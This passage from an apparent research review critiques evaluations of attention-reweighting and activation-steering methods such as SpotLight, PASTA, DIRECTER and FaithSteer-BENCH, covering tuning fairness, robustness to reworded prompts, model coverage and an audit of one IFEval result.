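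The study deserves credit for running that search and reporting both versions. But it chose the competing methods' steering strengths using IFEval, which inflates their scores there, and then used the same strengths for every other task, where they may work less well. DIRECTER also kept fixed settings throughout, but its check on each token adapts to the prompt. Adding that check to PASTA and SpotLight undid much of the damage from their default settings, so a good part of DIRECTER's advantage may come from the check rather than its way of steering.

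### Stress tests with the strength held fixed

A method can pass all these comparisons and still fail when users phrase their requests differently. *FaithSteer-BENCH* (Ding, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tests for this by choosing one steering strength on separate calibration data and keeping it fixed. The method then goes through three gates, which check whether it controls the behaviour on ordinary prompts, whether the model keeps its general abilities, and whether the control survives altered prompts. The alterations include assigned roles, new templates, translation, fewer examples and Base64 encoding.

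The benchmark covers four activation-steering methods in six models from the Llama 2, Gemma and Qwen2.5 families. On the first stage's multiple-choice questions about hallucination, Llama-2-7B-Chat chose the right option 58% of the time without steering, 84% with Contrastive Activation Addition, and 28% with either of two methods based on principal components. In Qwen2.5-7B, Contrastive Activation Addition raised the score from 52% to 56%.

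Changing the prompt often weakened control. In the same Llama model, a role prompt lowered the control score of Contrastive Activation Addition from 0.78 to 0.67, and a new template lowered it to 0.72. In Qwen2.5-7B, where the method had little effect to begin with, the score barely changed in either case. Ding and colleagues also report that some methods reduced general ability. They chose the strength that gave the most control on the calibration data, without a limit on side effects, so a lower strength might have avoided part of that loss.

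These numbers are weak evidence about attention reweighting, because a steering vector stays the same when the user rewords an instruction, while a boost applies to the new wording. Fixing the strength in advance and testing general ability are still just as useful for reweighting. Altered prompts are a natural test for PASTA, which picks its heads using prompts of a certain form, and for any software that has to find the span automatically. Multiple-choice questions would be a poor test because they can't show whether the model's text has collapsed.

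Researchers have run only mild tests of whether reweighting results carry over to other settings. SpotLight improved refusals whether its instructions came before or after the user's question, and DIRECTER scored about the same with four other prompt templates as with its usual one.

### Which models the evidence covers

The evidence for boosting attention to an instruction or fact in a prompt comes from models ranging from GPT-J and LLaMA-7B to Qwen3 and Gemma 3, which were released in 2025. Most have between 3 and 14 billion parameters, and the largest has 72 billion. None of these studies tested a model from late 2026. Other work may have tested one, but these results don't show whether the gains persist in current models.

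The gain from steering depends as much on how well the unsteered model already does the task as on the model's age, so a newer model could benefit a lot on one task and not at all on another. The 8B and 14B versions of Qwen3 already change pronouns almost perfectly, so steering can hardly help and can easily do harm. On changed facts, the unsteered score falls from 45.0% for the 4B model to 37.6% for the 14B model, which leaves the larger model more room to improve.

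### An audit of one result

SpotLight raised Llama-3.1-8B's score on IFEval from 42% to 51%. This is a good result to check because a second study tested the same model on the same benchmark.

| Check | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Good prompt as baseline | Weak | No markers or worked examples for comparison, and the unsteered score is 31 points below the other study's |
| Random control | Partial | Single heads and single layers often did worse than no steering, but nobody boosted an unrelated span |
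| Untouched test set | Unclear | The preprint chose among four targets without naming a validation set, and the published paper has the same IFEval scores |
| Equal tuning | No | PASTA ran at α = 0.01 with 75 heads in every model |
| Correctness and general ability | Mostly passed | HotpotQA improved, and harmless requests still got answers in most models |
| Several models | Passed, with a caveat | All seven gained, but the rebuilt version gained clearly in only one of four further tests |

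The unclear test set matters least, because picking the best of four equally good targets on 541 prompts would probably add less than two points by luck. Unequal tuning affects the comparison with PASTA but not the gain over the unsteered model. The low baseline is the serious problem, because the result doesn't show how much of the 9-point gain would remain with prompts that already work well. The rebuilt version's 2.8-point gain is a better guide for a user of Llama-3.1-8B whose prompts succeed about 73% of the time, though a gain that small could be due to chance.
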